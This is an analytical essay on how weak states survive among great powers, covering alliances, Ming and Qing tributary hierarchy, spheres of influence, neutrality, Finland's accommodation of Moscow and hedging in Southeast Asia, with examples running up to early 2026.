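China's rise may be restoring a counterweight to the United States. Brooks and Wohlforth argued in 2023 that the world was still neither bipolar nor multipolar. In a reply published by the Cato Institute, Joshua Shifrinson agreed that the United States was the strongest state but called unipolarity "an artifact of the past". Toft's *From Unipolarity to Bipolarity* describes a shift to two great powers. Even if Toft is right, a weak state benefits only where the second power will act. When American forces captured Venezuela's president, China and Russia, which both had close ties with his government, objected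 but sent no troops.

### Whether a protector keeps its promise

An alliance deters an attack on a weak state only if the attacker thinks the protector might keep its promise. Wikisum's *Walt*, a set of notes on *The Origins of Alliances*, explains Walt's view that alliances against a common danger are naturally credible, because each member is defending itself. A weak state that sides with the stronger power needs its new partner to prove, by making some sacrifice, that it will not turn against the weak state.

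Protectors also make it harder for themselves to stay out of a war. The small American garrison in West Berlin could not have held the city against the Soviet army, but an attack would have killed American soldiers, and a president could hardly have ignored that. Permanent bases and joint commands have a similar effect. A treaty alone may leave a protector considerable discretion. Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty treats an attack on one member as an attack on all, but commits each member only to "such action as it deems necessary".

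A doubtful promise can still deter an attacker. In the earlier example, a one-in-three chance that an ally would inflict a loss of 9 was enough to make restraint the better choice. If the loss were 50, as it might be in a nuclear war, a 5 per cent chance would be enough. Denis Healey, Britain's defence secretary in the 1960s, said that 5 per cent credibility would deter the Russians but that it took 95 per cent to reassure the Europeans.

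Donald Trump's second term has reduced that reassurance. In March 2025 he said that the United States might not defend allies who spent too little on their armed forces, and his administration stopped sending Ukraine arms and intelligence for about a week. In June, on his way to a NATO summit, he said that Article 5 could be defined in different ways. When he threatened to seize Greenland in January 2026, several European governments sent small groups of soldiers to the island. They were far too few to defend it, but an attacking American force would have had to confront them.

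European governments have responded by balancing through arms. Germany changed its constitution in March 2025 to allow more borrowing for defence. At the June summit, NATO members promised to raise defence and related spending to 5 per cent of output by 2035, and in July Britain and France announced that they could coordinate their nuclear forces. American demands and fear of Russia also explain the extra spending, so it is not purely a sign of distrust of the United States. The nuclear announcement is better evidence of distrust, because Europeans would need a British and French deterrent less if they fully trusted the American one.

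This evidence concerns the allies' confidence in the American guarantee, which Russia may judge differently. Russia has not invaded a NATO member, but with most of its army fighting in Ukraine, it might not have done so even without the guarantee. When about twenty Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025, Polish and Dutch aircraft shot some of them down. The incident tested the alliance's willingness to respond to a small intrusion, but it barely tested American willingness to fight a large war. If Healey was right, the guarantee may continue to deter Russia long after Europeans have stopped relying on it.

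### When others can still outweigh the leader

Weak states have a choice of protectors only if there are several strong actors. Two can be enough to prevent domination, and Waltz argued that two superpowers cannot leave balancing to others because nobody else is strong enough to do it. But each may decide that defending a country next to the other is not worth a war. The United States did not fight for Hungary in 1956 or for Czechoslovakia in 1968, when Soviet troops crushed reform movements there.

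Strong states also need time to recognise the danger and combine against it. Qin's rivals had 135 years between its reforms and its final conquest, and still failed to use that time. When a leader expands by conquest, each victim is a warning to the others, but a leader that grows faster at home may pass half of the total power without attacking anyone. Other states would have to act against it before it had done them any harm.

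Finally, the other states must still have enough combined strength to balance the strongest. European coalitions could draw on Russia and the United States, but a system that covers the whole world has no outside powers to join them. If one state outweighed all the rest, even after allowing for distance and the advantage of defence, better cooperation could not restore the balance. The fate of weak states would then depend on how hard they were to rule and what the strongest state wanted from them.

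## Hierarchical orders from tributary systems to spheres of influence

In 1427 the Vietnamese rebel leader Le Loi defeated a large army that Ming China had sent to keep control of his country. He then asked the Chinese emperor to accept him as a vassal and promised to pay tribute. Although he had won independence, he thought it safer to accept inferior status than to claim equality with a much larger neighbour.

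In a hierarchy, a weaker state accepts some of a stronger state's authority in return for protection or other benefits. This can let a weak state survive when no coalition could outweigh its neighbour, provided that the strong state would rather have obedience than territory.

### Protection in exchange for obedience

The American political scientist David Lake argues in *Regional hierarchy* (2009) that the lack of a world government does not make every relation between two states anarchic. He thinks scholars overlook authority between states because they look for a legal office. A governor has authority because he or she won an election under a constitution, but no constitution puts one state in charge of another. Lake argues that authority can also grow out of an exchange. A dominant state supplies order, which he defines as Bull did, and a subordinate state complies because order is worth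 more to it than the freedom it gives up. If enough subordinates regard this arrangement as rightful, they will also accept the dominant state's right to punish one that disobeys.

Lake treats authority as a matter of degree. In a sphere of influence, the dominant state only forbids its subordinates to ally with other great powers. In a protectorate it directs much of their security policy, and in an empire it directs almost everything. He used four indicators to measure American authority over other countries between 1950 and 2000.

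| Measure | How Lake calculates it | Why it suggests authority |
|---|---|---|
| Troops | American military personnel in the country, divided by its population | Washington can restrain the host or draw it into a war |
| Independent alliances | One divided by the number of allies the country does not share with the United States, counting the country itself as one (zero if it has no American alliance) | The country has nobody else to turn to |
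| Currency | Four steps, from a floating exchange rate to use of the dollar | American monetary policy becomes the country's own |
| Trade | Trade with the United States as a share of output, minus the shares for the other permanent members of the Security Council | American economic pressure would hurt |

An American ally with no other allies scores 1 on the second measure, and one with four separate allies scores 0.2. Lake adds the first two measures into an index of security hierarchy and the other two into an index of economic hierarchy. In 1995 Panama ranked highest on the security index and Canada on the economic index.

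He found that countries high on the security index spend a smaller share of their output on defence. Subordinate states also trade more, especially with one another, and the United States is more likely to help them in a crisis. In return, they more often join its wars, sometimes only in name. Nearly all the Latin American states followed the United States into the world wars, but few sent anything.

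*Rules and Enforcement*, a set of teaching notes, re-runs Lake's data with a different statistical model and supports the finding on defence. A country at Panama's 1995 level of subordination is estimated to spend a share of its output on defence about three-quarters lower than a similar country outside the hierarchy, with a margin of error from roughly 40 to 90 per cent. The predicted chance of starting a military dispute in a given year falls from about 8 per cent to below 1 per cent for the most subordinate countries. Economic hierarchy has no clear relation to defence spending or to starting disputes. This makes sense if protection is what matters, since soldiers can shield or restrain a country in a way that a shared currency can't. American troops in South Korea would draw the United States into any war that the North started, and they also discourage the South from provoking one.

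Panama's position at the top of the index shows a weakness in it. In December 1989 American forces, many of them already based in Panama, invaded and seized its ruler, Manuel Noriega. A count of soldiers per head does not distinguish a host that wants them from one that cannot make them leave. Lake intends his measures to capture authority and not mere coercion, because he argues that governments could loosen most of these ties if they wished. That is plausible for Canada and less so for Panama. Causation may also run the other way, with countries that spend little on defence being the ones that ask for American troops. Allen, Flynn and Vandusky-Allen (2015) found that among members of NATO, larger American deployments in the region were associated with higher defence spending.

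Lake also compares whole regions. Between 1950 and 2000 American authority was greatest in the Americas and also high in Western Europe, although American economic authority over Western Europe had vanished by the 1970s. By 2000 war between neighbours had become almost unthinkable in North America and Western Europe. Governments still feared attack in South Asia, the Middle East and southern Africa, where the United States had little authority. Lake calls this a correlation and does not claim to have shown the cause. Western Europe was also rich, democratic and afraid of the Soviet Union, which may help explain its peace. Southeast Asia is an exception, because its governments built their regional association, ASEAN, largely outside American authority.

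### Tribute to the Ming and Qing emperors

China's relations with its neighbours under the Ming (1368–1644) and Qing (1644–1911) dynasties offer a much longer record than Lake's data, which cover one dominant state over fifty years. Scholars call these relations the tributary system. The system rested on two practices, which *War, Rebellion, and Intervention under Hierarchy* (Kang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2018) describes for Vietnam.

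The first practice was investiture, in which the emperor recognised a foreign ruler as the lawful king of his country. This gave the king an advantage over rivals at home. When two families claimed Vietnam in the 1530s, both asked the Ming court for recognition. The Ming gathered an army of 100,000 on the border. In 1540 the head of one family crossed the border with forty officials, crawling and bareheaded, to submit. He gave up a small piece of land, and the army withdrew.

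The second was the tribute mission. Vietnam sent 74 to the Ming court, about one every four years, and 42 to the Qing court between 1644 and 1839. A mission could include hundreds of scholars, interpreters, physicians and servants, who spent months on the road and then about half a year in Beijing. The envoys knelt three times, touched their heads to the floor three times at each kneeling, and presented local products. The emperor's gifts in return were often worth more than the tribute, according to China Hands' *Evolutionary History of the Chinese Tributary System* (2025). Highly ranked countries could send missions more often and trade more during each visit, so a king had a commercial reason to accept a lower title than the emperor's. Missions also carried news, which helped each court judge the other's intentions.

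In most years, China asked for little beyond tribute. The first Ming emperor left his successors a list of fifteen countries they were not to invade, including Korea, Japan and Vietnam. Vietnamese kings ran their own country and called themselves emperors to their own subjects.

### Kang's count of wars

The political scientist David Kang thinks this accepted inequality kept the peace. In *East Asia before the West* (2010), he counts only two large wars among China, Korea, Vietnam and Japan between 1368 and 1841. The first was the Ming occupation of Vietnam from 1407. The second began in 1592, when the Japanese ruler Hideyoshi invaded Korea and China sent an army to defend it, as Lake's exchange would require.

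The result depends on which wars count. In *International Relations Discovers the Chinese Tribute System*, the historian Hansen (2011) reports that Kang began with a Chinese list of 672 wars and judged six to be major. Besides the two above, they were the Manchu conquest of China, the Manchu invasions of Korea, the Chinese conquest of Xinjiang and the Opium War with Britain. None of these was between two of his four states. The invasions of Korea do not qualify because they took place before the Manchus ruled China as the Qing dynasty.

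Kang and his colleagues later coded a Vietnamese court chronicle covering 1365 to 1789. More than two-thirds of its 279 violent incidents were internal, mostly revolts and struggles for the throne. Their table shows war with other states in 39 of the 424 years, though their introduction gives 27, and much of that war took place during the Ming occupation. They found hardly any sign that Vietnam prepared for war with China after the occupation. But they acknowledge that these data cannot show whether hierarchy caused the peace, because China and Vietnam were in a hierarchy throughout the period.

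Geography also makes a total of two wars less remarkable, because only two of the six pairs among the four states, China-Korea and China-Vietnam, shared a land border. The same hierarchy did not protect every weak member. Champa, a kingdom south of Vietnam, sent tribute to China and appealed to it for help. China intervened briefly, but Vietnam kept taking Champa's land and absorbed the last of it in 1832.

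### Coercion behind the ritual

The realist political scientist Yuan-kang Wang argues in *Explaining the Tribute System* (2016) that the system was mainly a product of power. His evidence comes from the tenth to the thirteenth centuries, when China had neighbours as strong as itself. The Song dynasty dealt with the Liao empire to its north as an equal, and from 1005 paid it silver and silk every year. In the 1140s the Song emperor accepted the rank of vassal to the Jin, who had driven his dynasty out of northern China. If Confucian belief in China's superiority had produced the hierarchy, the Song would not have ranked below the Jin.

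In *‘Getting Asia right’* (2023), Victoria Hui questions how willingly China's neighbours obeyed it. She cites evidence that the Ming demanded people as well as goods from Korea and considered annexing it. Korea adopted its policy of "serving the great" after hearing that the Ming had invaded Vietnam. Its king told officials to serve the Ming with complete integrity while strengthening fortifications and storing supplies. Hui attributes China's later restraint towards Vietnam partly to its defeats there, when Vietnamese forces drove out the Ming in the 1420s and a Qing army in 1789.

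Qing dominance over Korea also began with force, when a Manchu army invaded in the winter of 1636 and made the Korean king kneel before its emperor. Two centuries of orderly tribute missions followed. Neither side needed to fight again, but that is little evidence of whether Koreans thought the arrangement was rightful.

The conquest of Inner Asia was much harsher. Peter Perdue's *China Marches West* (2005) describes how the Qing destroyed the Zunghars, a Mongol people who had built a rival state in what is now Xinjiang. In the 1750s, after a revolt, the Qianlong emperor ordered his generals to kill the men who resisted. A nineteenth-century Chinese scholar estimated that smallpox killed 40 per cent of Zunghar households, the army killed 30 per cent, and 20 per cent fled. In an interview with Rorotoko, Kang acknowledges "endemic conflict" on the frontier alongside the peace among the four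 states, and he attributes the difference to the rules that the four shared. Hansen doubts this explanation because steppe peoples, including the Manchus, learned the tributary forms within a few years.

Kang's critics are more convincing about how these hierarchies began and who could escape them, but Kang seems right that ritual mattered once they existed. After 1427 neither China nor Vietnam could be sure what the other wanted. A regular act of submission let Vietnam show, with little effort, that it had no designs on China, and let China show that submission was enough. Hansen points out that the system was limited because it had no way to recognise that a country had become stronger or weaker, so only a war could change the ranking.

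### Victors that bind themselves

The Ming emperors promised restraint, but nothing prevented them from changing their minds, and one invaded Vietnam despite his father's list. In *After Victory* (2001), the American political scientist G. John Ikenberry examines how a dominant state that has just won a great war might make such a promise believable. The victor can dominate the others, abandon them, or try to turn its temporary lead into an order that lasts. In the third course, which Ikenberry calls strategic restraint, the victor joins institutions that limit what it may do and give weaker states a say. The weaker states accept its leadership because they have less reason to fear domination or abandonment.

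The victor gives up some of what it could take now for arrangements that will still favour it when it is weaker. Suppose domination would bring it 10 in the first period, but only 8, 6, 4 and 2 in the next four as its lead shrinks, for a total of 30. If the weaker states accept rules that bring the victor 6.5 in each period, it gets 32.5. But if its lead never shrank, domination would bring 50. The bargain therefore appeals to a victor that expects to decline, and a state that expected advanced AI to make its lead permanent would have much less reason to bind itself.

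Ikenberry compared the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945 and found that states bound themselves to institutions most extensively after 1945. The United States was then far more powerful than the others, so it had a lot to offer. The main partners were also democracies, whose open debates let others see what they were likely to do. The United States helped to found the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund and NATO, and its European allies wanted it to stay.

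Lake's history of NATO's founding shows more pressure than this suggests. A 1949 American law required countries that received military aid to grant the United States bases and operating rights. NATO's supreme commander in Europe was always an American general. Washington also used the prospect that it would rearm Germany, alone if necessary, to make other Europeans accept its terms. Institutions bound the weaker states at least as much as the strong one. In 1971 President Richard Nixon ended the dollar's convertibility into gold without consulting the allies whose currencies depended on it.

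The best evidence of American restraint is how the United States responded in 1966, when President Charles de Gaulle withdrew France from NATO's joint command and told the Americans to remove their forces. They left, and NATO moved its headquarters from near Paris to Belgium. The United States could have refused, and its decision to comply made its leadership easier for others to accept. It showed no such restraint in Guatemala in 1954, where the Central Intelligence Agency helped to overthrow an elected government. Strategic restraint described American policy towards rich allies much better than its policy closer to home.

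That policy is now under strain even among the allies. The World Trade Organization's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, because successive American administrations have blocked new judges. In 2025 Donald Trump imposed tariffs on nearly every trading partner, and in January 2026 he threatened Denmark over Greenland and ordered withdrawal from 66 international organisations and agreements. This is hard to reconcile with Ikenberry's reasoning. In the example, a leader gains by breaking the rules in the first two periods, when it could take 10 or 8, and should keep them afterwards. China's rise suggests that the United States is past those first two periods. The administration evidently thinks otherwise, or thinks that allies have been getting more out of the rules than the United States has.

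### The Monroe Doctrine and the Soviet bloc

In a sphere of influence, one great power claims a privileged say over a region and tries to exclude its rivals. This requires less of the great power than Ikenberry's bargain does. It need not give its neighbours any voice, and its main promise may be to leave a rival alone elsewhere.

In 1823 President James Monroe declared the American continents closed to new European colonies. The United States had a small navy, and the Monroe Doctrine relied in practice on Britain, which wanted to trade with the new Latin American republics. The doctrine protected weak states from Europe but not from the United States, which took about half of Mexico's territory in 1848. After British, German and Italian warships blockaded Venezuela over unpaid debts in 1902, President Theodore Roosevelt added a corollary, arguing that because the United States would not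 let Europeans intervene, it might have to act as an "international police power" itself. American troops then occupied Haiti from 1915 to 1934 and the Dominican Republic from 1916 to 1924.

The United States later sought its neighbours' approval. When it sent troops to the Dominican Republic in 1965, the Organization of American States turned the operation into a joint force under a Brazilian commander, though the number of Latin American soldiers never reached 14 per cent of the number of Americans. The organisation had also voted for trade sanctions on Cuba in 1964. Lake regards such votes as evidence that other governments accepted American authority. Some did, but others depended on American loans and markets, and it is impossible to tell from a vote which reason was decisive.

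The Soviet Union enforced its sphere in Eastern Europe more openly. In November 1956 Hungary's government announced that it was leaving the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. Soviet tanks entered Budapest three days later, about 2,500 Hungarians died, and the prime minister, Imre Nagy, was later hanged. Czechoslovakia's leaders learned from this and promised in 1968 to stay in the alliance while they ended censorship and loosened party control, but the Soviet Union and four allies invaded anyway. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, then claimed a right to intervene wherever socialism was in danger. Romania refused to join the invasion and publicly condemned it, but its Communist Party kept firm control at home and Moscow left it alone. Finland, outside the bloc, kept its democracy by deferring to Moscow on foreign policy.

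So following Moscow's foreign policy was not enough for a member of the Soviet bloc, because Moscow believed that a freer press would eventually lose it an ally. It was probably right. In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev signaled that Soviet troops would no longer keep these governments in power, and most fell within months. The Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991, and by 2009 the territory of every former member except the Soviet Union lay within NATO. The Soviet hierarchy had not rested on consent, since it collapsed once the threat of force disappeared, whereas NATO continued after France withdrew its troops from the alliance's command in 1966.

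### Venezuela in January 2026

The Trump administration has revived the Monroe Doctrine by name. Its *National Security Strategy*, published in December 2025, announced a "Trump Corollary" under which the United States would deny outside competitors the ability to place forces in the Western Hemisphere or control its vital assets. The restriction covers ports, mines and telecommunications as well as military bases, so it limits whom Latin American governments may do business with.

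On 3 January 2026 American forces bombed targets around Caracas, captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him to New York to face drug charges. Dozens of people died, including 32 Cubans according to the Cuban government. Maduro had stayed in power after a 2024 election that most outside observers believed he had lost. Trump said that the United States would "run" Venezuela until a suitable transition and that American dominance in the hemisphere would "never be questioned again". His administration called the operation law enforcement. António Guterres, the secretary-general of the United Nations, called it a dangerous precedent.

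The United States did not occupy Venezuela. Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president, and within days Trump announced that the country would hand over 30 to 50 million barrels of oil, with the proceeds under his control. ABC News reported that Washington also told Rodríguez to cut ties with China, Russia, Iran and Cuba.

This resembles what Lake's *Indirect Rule* describes, in which a group inside the weaker country adopts the dominant state's preferred policies in exchange for its support. Lake expects such rule where the dominant state has valuable assets at stake and can govern with little effort. Venezuela has the largest reported oil reserves in the world, and Rodríguez already controlled a working state. But her government complied under the threat of a second attack, so in exchange it mainly received safety from attack by the United States itself. The region's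 governments did not confer authority on the operation either. Brazil, Mexico, Colombia and Chile condemned it, while Argentina's president welcomed it.

Venezuela is a clear case of survival with much reduced autonomy. It remains a member of the United Nations with its borders intact, and it would still count as a living state under Fazal's definition because it has not formally given up control of its foreign policy.

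### Why a strong state may prefer obedience

A state that conquers a country has to govern its population. Suppose a conquered country would yield 5 in each period but soldiers and officials would cost 3, so that *v*, the later gain from seizure, is 2. If a local government hands over bases, trade or oil worth 2.5 and needs 0.3 in support, the strong state gets 2.2 by leaving it in place. The local rulers also know the language and the taxpayers, and they take much of the blame. The Ming reached this conclusion about Vietnam after ruling it for twenty years at great expense.

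The weak state loses the right to choose its allies, and sometimes it also loses control over its domestic affairs. Investiture gave the Chinese court a say in who ruled Vietnam, and the Brezhnev Doctrine gave Moscow a say in what Czechs could print. The losses also fall unevenly within the weak state. A ruler who relies on outside support has less need to please his own people, and Lake finds that indirect rule by the United States has bred anti-Americanism. People who dislike the terms may then turn against the government that accepted them, which makes that government less useful to its protector.

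Restraint is most likely to end when the strong state no longer gets what it wants from obedience. The subordinate may try to leave, as Hungary did, or its rulers may lose control, as in Vietnam before both Chinese interventions. Restraint can also end through no fault of the subordinate, if direct rule becomes cheaper or more tempting. In the example, cutting the cost of governing from 3 to 2.5 is enough to make seizure the strong state's better option in every later period.

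The Indian kingdom of Awadh had accepted British troops and given up half its territory in an 1801 treaty. It remained loyal, but by the 1850s the East India Company was confident that it could govern Awadh better and collect the revenue itself. It annexed the kingdom in 1856, and the king disarmed his soldiers to avoid a battle he would lose. The next year Awadh became a centre of the great revolt against British rule. Britain crushed the revolt at enormous cost and then renounced further annexations. It did not restore Awadh, but more than five hundred other princely states survived under its authority until 1947.

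## How small states protect themselves by neutrality, accommodation and hedging

Awadh had no rival power to turn to, and little to offer that the East India Company could not collect for itself. Small states in better positions have protected themselves by staying neutral, by accommodating the neighbour they most fear, or by hedging, which means cooperating with rival great powers at the same time to avoid depending on either. Each strategy gives a stronger state something it would lose by attacking, which raises *g*, the stronger state's gain from leaving the small state alone.

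### Belgium and Switzerland as neutrals

A neutral state helps neither side in a war and lets neither use its territory. Thorhallsson and Steinsson's *Small State Foreign Policy* (2017) draws on Efraim Karsh, who argued that a neutral has to convince larger states that it is no threat to them. A neutral can also make itself more useful than it would be as an ally or a conquest, for example by carrying messages between enemies.

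The great powers guaranteed the neutrality of Switzerland in 1815 and of Belgium in 1839. When France and Prussia went to war in 1870, Britain signed treaties with both, promising to fight whichever of them violated Belgium's neutrality, and neither violated it. Efremova (2019), in *Small States in Great Power Politics*, argues that a small state between two rivals can sometimes soften their rivalry. Belgium's neutrality at least kept the war from spreading to its territory.

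By 1914 Germany's generals had decided that speed mattered more than British hostility. They planned to defeat France before Russia could fully mobilise, and the quickest way around the French forts was through Belgium. On 2 August Germany demanded passage, offered to pay for any damage and gave Belgium twelve hours to answer. Belgium refused, and Britain kept its promise to defend it. German troops still killed more than 5,000 Belgian civilians in the first weeks and occupied nearly all of the country for four years.

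Belgium made a military agreement with France after the First World War but dropped it in 1936, hoping to stay out of another war between its neighbours. The following year Germany promised to respect its territory. In January 1940 a German officer carrying invasion plans crash-landed in Belgium. The government still refused to let in French and British troops, since that would have ended its neutrality and given Hitler an excuse to invade. Neutrality therefore kept Belgium from preparing with the only states that could help it. French and British troops entered only when Germany attacked on 10 May, and the Belgian army surrendered eighteen days later.

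Switzerland faced Germany with a smaller army. After France fell, General Henri Guisan moved most of his troops into the Alps, which meant giving up the lowland cities if the Germans came. His engineers mined the Gotthard and Simplon railway tunnels, which carried German coal to Italy, so an invasion would probably have destroyed what Germany most wanted to seize. Switzerland also sold Germany arms, and its national bank bought German gold, some of it looted, for more than a billion francs that Germany could spend abroad.

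| Condition | Belgium, 1914 | Belgium, 1940 | Switzerland, 1940–1944 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value as a route | The quickest way round the French forts | A way into France, and bait for the Allied armies | Rail lines to Italy that Germany could already use |
| Terrain | Mostly open, with forts on the Meuse | The same, with a fortified canal | Mountains behind exposed cities |
| Army | About 120,000 in the field | About 600,000 | More than 400,000 at full mobilisation |
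| Usefulness while independent | Little to Germany | Little to Germany | Transit, arms, currency and diplomatic services |
| Outside help | Britain joined the war | French and British troops arrived during the attack | None could easily have reached it |

Historians disagree about why Germany did not invade Switzerland in the Second World War. Many Swiss long credited their army, while others point to Switzerland's trade and gold dealings with Germany. Germany drafted invasion plans in 1940 but had no enemy to reach on the other side of the country. Location seems to have mattered most, because Belgium's much larger army did not make up for lying on the way to France.

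The Swiss gave up some control over their own affairs to stay neutral. The government censored newspapers, and border guards turned back thousands of refugees, many of them Jewish. Swiss pilots shot down several German aircraft in May and June 1940, until Guisan ordered them to stop. A neutral state's work as an intermediary depends on whether both sides trust it. After Switzerland adopted the European Union's sanctions on Russia in 2022, Russia refused to let it represent Ukraine's interests in Moscow.

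### Finland's course from 1939 to 2023

Finland belonged to the Russian Empire until 1917, and in 1939 its border ran about 30 kilometres from Leningrad. That August Germany and the Soviet Union secretly divided Eastern Europe into spheres of influence, and Germany left Finland to the Soviet Union. In October Stalin asked the Finns to move the border back, give up some islands and lease him a naval base at Hanko, in return for a larger but poorer area of Soviet Karelia. The Finns were willing to concede some land near Leningrad, but they feared that allowing a foreign base in their country would be the first step towards losing it.

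The Soviet Union attacked on 30 November and set up a puppet government under an exiled Finnish communist, which suggests that Stalin wanted more than a safer border. The Winter War lasted 105 days and killed about 25,000 Finns and at least 125,000 Soviet soldiers. By March 1940 the main Finnish line was breaking, and Finland accepted worse terms than those it had refused. It lost about a tenth of its territory and resettled more than 400,000 people, but Stalin dropped the puppet government.

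In June 1941 Finland joined Germany's attack on the Soviet Union to win back the land it had lost. Three years later it had to ask for an armistice. It paid heavy reparations, leased the Soviet Union a naval base at Porkkala, near Helsinki, and drove the German troops out of Lapland. Soviet forces did not occupy the country. Finnish troops had halted the Soviet summer offensive, and Stalin needed his divisions for the advance on Berlin. The Yugoslav communist Milovan Djilas recalled that at a dinner in January 1948 Stalin agreed that sparing Finland had been a mistake and said he had worried too much about the Americans. If this memory is accurate, Finland kept its freedom partly because Stalin was worried about the United States, which had promised Finland nothing.

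Finland and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in April 1948. Finland promised to resist any attack by Germany or its allies on Finnish territory, or on the Soviet Union through Finland, with Soviet help if it was needed and both governments agreed to it. Hungary and Romania had accepted much broader alliances with Moscow a few weeks earlier, whereas the preamble to the Finnish treaty acknowledged Finland's wish to stay out of conflicts between great powers. The Soviet Union got a northern neighbour that would not host its enemies, without having to govern a hostile population.

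The arrangement limited Finland's foreign policy and reached into its domestic politics. Finland had already turned down American Marshall aid in 1947, and it stayed out of NATO. In 1958 Moscow withdrew its ambassador and held up trade until a Finnish government it disliked resigned. In 1961, a few months before a Finnish presidential election, Moscow asked for military consultations under the treaty. President Urho Kekkonen flew to Siberia to meet the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who let the matter drop. The main opposition candidate had withdrawn, and Kekkonen won easily. Parliament extended his term in 1973 without an election, and he stayed in office for more than twenty-five years.

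Public debate in Finland became more cautious. A Finnish publisher declined the first volume of Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's *The Gulag Archipelago*, on the Soviet prison camps, and a Swedish publisher then issued it in Finnish. West German critics called this kind of deference to Moscow "Finlandization". Finns imposed some of it on themselves, and President Urho Kekkonen found Moscow's displeasure useful against his rivals at home. But Finland kept competitive elections, private companies and a conscript army. The Soviet Union returned Porkkala in 1956, and Finland signed a free-trade agreement with the European Economic Community in 1973.

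The treaty lapsed after the Soviet Union collapsed, and Finland joined the European Union in 1995. It stayed outside NATO but kept the option of applying. In December 2021 Russia demanded that NATO admit no more members, and two months later it invaded Ukraine. Finnish support for joining rose from under a third in January 2022 to about three-quarters in May, when the government applied. Finland became a member on 4 April 2023, after Turkey had held up its entry for months. Finland could join quickly because it had always kept its own army and its freedom to change governments.

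### Why accommodation failed in the Baltic states

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania received similar demands shortly before Finland did. Estonia had about 1.1 million people and faced a Soviet force on its border far larger than its own army. On 28 September 1939 it agreed to admit 25,000 Soviet troops, more than its peacetime army, and the other two signed similar treaties in October. Under the treaties, the Soviet bases were not to affect the countries' sovereignty, and for eight months Moscow mostly left their governments alone.

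In June 1940, as France was collapsing, the Soviet Union accused Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania of plotting against it and demanded new governments and entry for as many troops as it chose to send. None of the three fought. In July the occupiers held elections with a single permitted list in each country. The new parliaments asked to join the Soviet Union, which annexed them in August. The following June, Soviet police deported more than 40,000 people from the three countries.

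The restraint condition helps to explain how a concession can make a weak state less safe. Suppose that *g* = 3, *t* = 7, *v* = 2.5 and *d* = 0.9. Leaving the weak state alone is worth 30 to the strong state and seizing it is worth 29.5, so the strong state holds back. The weak state then admits foreign bases, which raises *g* to 3.2. But troops already inside the country also make seizure easier, so *t* rises to 10. Leaving the weak state alone is now worth 32 and seizing it 32.5, so it has lost its protection even though it is giving more. The Finns feared that a base at Hanko would have this effect.

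Finland's example does not show that the Baltic governments should have fought. Poland fought in 1939, and Germany and the Soviet Union partitioned it within weeks. Estonia had less room to retreat than Finland, and no other power was ready to help it. Finland also accommodated Moscow under better conditions, after the Soviet army had learned how hard it was to fight there and when Stalin had to consider the United States. Even so, Finland had to admit a Soviet base in 1944. The 1948 treaty worked largely because Moscow did not use that base as it had used its bases in Estonia.

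### Whether weak states balance or bandwagon

Finland's alignment with Germany in 1941 is hard to classify. In Walt's terms, Finland was balancing against the Soviet Union, which threatened it most. But Waltz defines bandwagoning as joining the stronger side, and Germany looked stronger in June 1941, so by his definition Finland was bandwagoning. Finland also wanted land, not only safety.

Walt wrote that "the weaker the state, the more likely it is to bandwagon" rather than balance. A tiny army adds little to a coalition, and its country may fall before help comes. The political scientist Jack Levy expected the same of weak states close to strong ones. Eric Labs disagreed in 1992, and Thorhallsson and Steinsson quote his finding that weak states bandwagon as rarely as great powers do. Labs thought a small state should ideally stay neutral when great powers fight, and ranked bandwagoning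 last among its choices.

In *Bandwagoning for Profit* (Schweller, 1994), the American political scientist Randall Schweller objects that Walt examined only states that faced a serious threat, and that Labs left out small states that wanted to gain territory. A study of only frightened states will mostly miss those that join a conqueror for a share of the winnings, which Schweller calls "jackal bandwagoning". Bavaria, Baden, Württemberg and Hesse-Darmstadt, for example, willingly joined Napoleon, who enlarged them at the expense of tiny German states.

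Schweller also argues that bandwagoning seldom requires much sacrifice, whereas balancing requires a great deal. The results in his own cases were mixed. Bavaria did well by changing sides just before Napoleon's defeat at Leipzig in 1813, and it stayed independent until 1871. Hungary, which Schweller lists among the states that profited from Hitler's conquests, regained land it had lost after the First World War. But German troops occupied Hungary in 1944, and it lost the land again in the peace settlement.

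Walt and Labs have the more relevant cases on the narrower issue of how a threatened small state protects itself. Schweller shows that weak states may also prey on weaker ones, so shared vulnerability does not make them natural allies. The statistical evidence is thin. Carter (2022), in *Revisiting the Bandwagoning Hypothesis*, noted that researchers had yet to test many theories about why weak states join powers that want to overturn the existing order.

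### Hedging in Southeast Asia

Many governments avoid both choices for as long as they can, and hedge instead. Cheng-Chwee Kuik, a political scientist at the National University of Malaysia, compares hedging to buying insurance. In *Getting hedging right* (2021), he defines it as behaviour in which a state facing high stakes and great uncertainty avoids taking sides and adopts opposite measures towards competing powers, so that it has something to fall back on. For example, the state may buy ships from one power and train with the other.

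*Spatiotemporal evolution of hedging effects in Asia-Pacific countries amid Sino-US competition* summarises the Asian security scholar Evelyn Goh's three-part account of hedging in Southeast Asia. Governments use indirect or "soft" balancing against China, engage with it politically and economically, and draw several great powers into regional arrangements so that each has a stake in the region's stability. Marston, in *The Struggle for Autonomy amidst Great Power Rivalry in Southeast Asia*, adds that these states combine limited deference to a great power with selective defiance.

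Suppose that siding with one of two rivals is worth 10 to a small state if that rival wins and −10 if it loses, while hedging is worth 4 in either case. The small state should choose a side only if it is more than 70 per cent sure of the winner. If both rivals begin to punish hedging, so that it is worth only 1, the threshold falls to 55 per cent. Great powers tolerate hedging because pressure might push the small state towards the other side. They have less reason to tolerate it once they think that the small state's trade or ports are already helping their rival.

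Scholars disagree about how common hedging is. *Reassessing Hedging* (2015), by Darren Lim and Zack Cooper, counts a state as hedging only if it leaves great powers unsure how far it shares their security interests. By this definition, much Asian trade with China is not hedging, because countries with American alliances or serious territorial disputes with China tend to balance against it. The Philippines fits this view. President Rodrigo Duterte courted Beijing after 2016, but Chinese ships kept harassing Filipino vessels, and his successor gave American forces access to four more bases in 2023.

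Malaysia has a dispute with China too, but has continued to hedge. It once relied on a defence agreement with Britain, which withdrew most of its forces from the region around 1971, and in 1974 it became the first member of ASEAN to open diplomatic relations with Beijing. Kuik (2024) calls it one of the few countries in the region to have left an alliance-based strategy. China claims waters off Borneo where Malaysia produces gas, and the Chinese coastguard patrols there. Malaysia usually protests in private and keeps drilling. It has bought patrol ships from China and trains with American forces.

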